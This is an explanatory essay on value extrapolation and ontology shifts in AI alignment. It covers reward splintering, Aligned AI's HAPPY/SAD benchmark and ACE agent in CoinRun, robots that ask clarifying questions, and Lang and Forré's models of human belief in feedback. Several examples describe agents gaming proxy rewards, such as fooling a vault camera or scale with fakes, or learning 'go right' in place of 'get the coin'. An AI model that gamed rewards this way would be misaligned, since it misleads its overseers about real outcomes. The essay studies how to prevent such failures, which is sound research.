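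A small example shows how a reward splinters. Suppose the old model records only the colour of objects, and the reward counts the red ones. The new model also records shape and texture. So far every red object has been a smooth cube, and every other object has been a furry blue egg. Then the reward

R = α · (red objects) + β · (cubes) + (1 − α − β) · (smooth objects)

gives the old score in every familiar situation, whatever α and β are. The choice starts to matter when a furry red cube turns up, even if it is the only one among a billion ordinary objects. "Count the red objects except that one" also fits the old scores, so the agent has to restrict itself to simple extensions, and someone has to define "simple", as with Colthurst's prior over utility functions.

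An agent can miss a splintering because of the order in which it discovers things. Suppose it meets blue cubes and red eggs while it still sees only colours. It goes on counting red objects, since it has no alternative. When it later learns about shapes, "count the red objects" already looks settled, so the update seems unambiguous. If the agent compared its newest model directly with its original training data, it would notice that "count the cubes" fits that data just as well. Tao and colleagues' triangle inequality limits how far a state can drift over many revisions of the model, but it doesn't preserve this kind of ambiguity, so the agent has to keep the original examples and check new models against them.

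Human answers are slow and expensive, so they are best saved for when the candidates disagree about something the agent might do. If nobody is available, the agent can act cautiously in different ways. Suppose that in the vault, one candidate rewards what the camera shows and the other rewards what the scale shows. Suppose also that hanging a picture always works, while guarding the real diamond succeeds 40 per cent of the time and otherwise leaves the vault empty.

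| Plan | Camera reward | Scale reward | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hang a picture | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Guard the diamond | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

An agent that maximises the average hangs the picture, while an agent that maximises the worst case guards the diamond. The second rule is safer here, but with a long list of candidates, every plan may score badly on at least one of them. Neither rule helps if the agent can also put a stone on the scale, because both candidates then agree in giving the fake a 1.

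### Tests with faces and coins

The agent also needs a way to produce the candidates. Armstrong describes a simple task in which each image shows two zeros, one above the other, or two ones. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but every curve of every digit would also distinguish the images. The agent can use unlabelled images to learn which features matter. If it later sees a zero above a one, it learns that the top and bottom digits can vary separately. If it sees digits whose left and right halves don't match, it learns to treat the halves as separate features.

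*Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization*, a post from Armstrong's company Aligned AI, turns this into a test. In the labelled images, smiling faces have the word "HAPPY" written on them and other faces have "SAD". A second, unlabelled set includes images where the word and the face conflict. An algorithm has to produce two classifiers, one that reads the word and one that recognises the smile. Asking a person about one conflicting image then settles which classifier was wanted, so the answer corrects the algorithm's whole goal and not just the label for that image.

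The task gets harder as conflicts get rarer. An existing method, DivDis, trains several classifiers that agree on the labelled images and are as statistically independent as possible on the rest. This works best when half of the unlabelled images conflict, because word and smile are then independent. When only 10 per cent conflict, the word predicts the smile nine times out of ten, so independence is the wrong goal. Aligned AI's method reached 92.5 per cent accuracy with 10 per cent conflicting, and averaged about 90 per cent across conflict rates from 0 to 30 per cent. The baseline is 75 per cent, the score for two copies of a perfect word-reader, which would be right about every word and half of the smiles.

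One commenter saw this as a clustering problem, in which an algorithm sorts images into four groups and works out which pairs belong together. They added that an agent prepared for every possible split would need more than two classifiers. Armstrong agreed in the interview that the choice of two is a human judgement about which features are important.

In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) moved from images to an agent that acts. CoinRun is a video game in which a figure runs past monsters and lava to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so "get the coin" and "get to the right" earned the same reward. In the test levels, the coin could be anywhere. Their agent, ACE, explored 50 of these levels without receiving any reward and produced two candidate rewards. One version of the agent maximised their average. For another version,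 a person looked at two pictures, one for each candidate, and chose the right one, and the agent then trained on its own estimate of that reward. The researchers tested each agent on 50,000 levels.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Always moves right, jumping at random | 55.50% |
| Standard training | 59.13% |
| ACE, average of both candidates | 65.42% |
| ACE, after one human answer | 71.70% |

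The standard agent barely beat the one that just ran right, and it sometimes jumped against the end wall endlessly with the coin behind it. In the same situation, ACE went back for the coin. This is an improvement, but even with the right candidate ACE missed the coin in more than a quarter of the levels. Armstrong and colleagues don't report how an agent trained on the true reward in the test levels would score, so it is unclear whether ACE missed because of the learned reward or because of the agent's skill at the game.

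The algorithm is also proprietary. When Leask, Armstrong and Gorman presented an earlier demonstration on images, a reader asked for technical details and learned that a later paper would provide them. The CoinRun paper describes ACE's inputs and outputs, but not how it finds the candidates.

These experiments also test something easier than an ontology shift. A critic of Armstrong's framework gives the example of a classifier that has seen only black cats and white dogs and then meets a white cat. The white cat is new, but the classifier's features are still pixels. Likewise, CoinRun's training levels contained both coins and end walls, and only the coin's position changed. Armstrong regards a repainted car and a new physics as two ends of one continuum. That may be right, but all the experimental results come from changes closer to the repainted car.

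More recent work on robots concentrates on what the robot asks the human. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) starts from a few demonstrations of a task and measures how much each feature varies across them. It also simulates robots that optimise a feature and robots that ignore it, to learn how much variation to expect in each case. If the demonstrations don't clearly fit one or the other, the robot tells the person in ordinary language which features it is unsure about. Drawing the person's attention to a feature helps to distinguish real indifference to it from a demonstration that happened to leave it open. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) uses the same detection to adjust the robot's initial beliefs about the reward and to direct the person's attention when they compare two courses of action.

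In *Asking Smarter Questions*, the reward of a state is a weighted sum of k known features, and the robot learns the k weights. It can discover that it doesn't know how much a listed feature matters, but not that the list is missing a feature, which is what a new ontology would reveal.

Armstrong (2026), in *Value generalisation Theory of Change*, proposes a research programme on this larger problem. It aims to build agents that can first recognise when a situation is new in a way that affects their values, then select the concepts that bear on the situation so that they can ask a person a useful question, and finally extend their values with less and less help. The published experiments cover only simple cases of these abilities.

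### Modelling what the human believes

A person's answer is only as reliable as their understanding of the case. If someone watches the vault's camera and gives the fake a high rating, an agent that takes the rating literally will learn to value fakes. Lang and Forré propose interpreting feedback using a model of what the person believed when they gave it.

Such a belief model keeps their formula for the true score, G = Σ_ω λ_ω · R_ω, which weights the strength λ_ω of each feature by how much the person likes it. It adds ε_ω(o), the strength that the person believes the feature has after observing o. The score the person gives is then

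J(o) = Σ_ω ε_ω(o) · R_ω

A learning program takes J as input, solves this equation for the weights R_ω and uses them to calculate G. In the vault example, suppose the only feature is whether the diamond is present. The person sees a diamond on the screen, believes it is there (ε = 1) and gives a rating of 1, so R = 1. In the fake vault there is no diamond, so λ = 0 and G = 0. The program calculates the correct score from a mistaken rating because its calculation accounts for the person's mistake.

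Feedback doesn't always determine the weights. Suppose there is a second feature, that the vault's defences injure a visitor, and the person never sees anything that suggests an injury. Then ε is zero for that feature in every observation, and any weight on it fits the ratings. Lang and Forré call a belief model complete if no such ambiguity about the true scores remains. A model is complete exactly when the feature strengths of every course of events are a weighted sum, possibly with negative coefficients, of the strengths that the person believes in after various observations.

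Suppose the person gives a rating of 1 when they believe the diamond is safe and nobody is hurt, and 0.4 when they believe it is safe and a visitor is hurt. Subtracting the first rating from the second gives −0.6 for an injury alone. The program can therefore score a case nobody has rated, in which the diamond is gone and a visitor is hurt. The observations don't have to be accurate. A staged video of an injury would work as long as the person believed it and the program knew that they did.

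Nobody knows a real person's belief model exactly, so Lang and Forré relax the requirement. A second model, with different features, covers the person's model if it can imitate that model for any values the person might have. For every choice of weights on the person's features, some weights on the second model's features must give the same true scores for all courses of events and the same ratings for all observations. If the covering model is also complete, the program can use it in place of the original. Some weights in the covering model reproduce both the ratings and the true scores, and completeness means that any others that fit the ratings give the same true scores, so the program can use any weights that fit.

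The two conditions are hard to meet together. A longer list of features is more likely to cover what the person has in mind, but each added feature brings another weight that the feedback may fail to determine.

The theory also assumes answers to some of the questions this literature studies. Before anyone knew about neutrons, people had the feature "diamond" and no feature for isotopes. To score a diamond made of carbon-14, the belief model needs a value of λ for how strongly that object counts as a diamond. No rating can supply that value. Whoever builds the belief model has to choose it, or trust a covering model that sets it implicitly.

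### Whether there is a right answer

People have lived through several revolutions in physics, but one sceptical argument is that this doesn't prove values survive a change of ontology. The argument begins with a robot that collects loose change around the house. Its world model contains coins, furniture and people, and its goal refers to coins. A prankster replaces the model with one based on particle physics. The utility function takes a list of objects as input, but the new model supplies particles, so the program crashes.

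People still function after they learn physics, and the sceptic's explanation is that they never finished translating their values into its terms. They still divide the world into themselves, other people and inanimate things, and treat pain as a sort of label attached to a person. They use physics for particular purposes, but have never had to decide which movements of particles are pain. In effect, they keep the old model as judge, which works as long as the world contains the kinds of thing that model was made for. They couldn't use it to decide how many votes to give someone who had made a million copies of their own mind. And because evolution put the everyday model together piece by piece, there may be no principled way to complete the translation.

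One reply is that a translation from the world to judgements already exists, because the world produces a picture in someone's head and the picture produces a judgement. New physics only describes the first step in more detail, and preferences never become undefined. Revising judgements that people dislike is a separate task. The sceptic answers that the first step would have to work for every possible state of the world, and nobody can say what that process is. Another problem is that if the first step produces whatever picture a person would actually form, a perfect forgery produces the same picture as the original and gets the same score.

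Others think the problem is that there are too many acceptable translations, rather than too few as the sceptic fears, because many different translations would keep the robot collecting coins in ordinary houses. On this view, only someone who insists on a uniquely correct translation needs to worry that none exists.

A different argument is that people might not want to keep some of their values after understanding them better. Many values began as rules of thumb, which tend to use rough concepts. For instance, someone may disapprove of betting and then learn from decision theory that every action with an uncertain result is a kind of bet. It is hard to go on disapproving of betting if it includes everyday actions such as getting out of bed. Happiness, personal identity and much else that people value might turn out to be similarly rough concepts.

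Critics say that this underrates the old concepts. Buying groceries carries a low risk and betting on a horse a high one, and a person can object to the bet without being confused about probability. People also kept valuing each other after learning that bodies are made of atoms. On this view, someone whose concept fails can describe in the new terms what they valued, or discover that they valued something that usually went with it. If neither is possible, the value may have been only a means to something else. A person can also keep valuing something after learning that it isn't there, as a child who looks forward to a cake and finds that nobody baked one is disappointed but still likes cake.

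The cake is a weak analogy for some cases. A believer may value certain things only because God approves of them, and those values depend on God's existence, whereas liking cake doesn't depend on any particular cake. An agent that values only conscious pleasure has nothing similar to value instead if it learns that nothing in its universe is conscious. One critic suggested that real values might be defined as those that survive such shifts, but that definition would make the claim true only by excluding the values that don't survive.

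Even if people can always re-describe what they value, they may do it differently. *Science-informed normativity* (2022) gives the example of two people who both believe that coercion is wrong. They come to accept that a mind has many parts, some of which pressure others, for example through guilt. One decides that the rule was only ever about other people and keeps forcing himself to do his duty. The other concludes that coercion inside a mind is wrong too and becomes gentler with himself. They began with nearly the same values and learned the same facts, and neither has made an obvious mistake.

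Armstrong accepts this kind of result. He doesn't believe in a true essence of human values that a method could find or miss, so he sees no theoretical guarantee of either success or failure. He points out that the men who wrote "all men are created equal" did not have votes for women in mind, yet there is a fairly direct line from the phrase to women's suffrage. In the AXRP interview he calls this a successful extrapolation. Someone who had to program the phrase into a machine in 1776 could not have derived the later meaning from the earlier one, and many people at the time would have rejected it.
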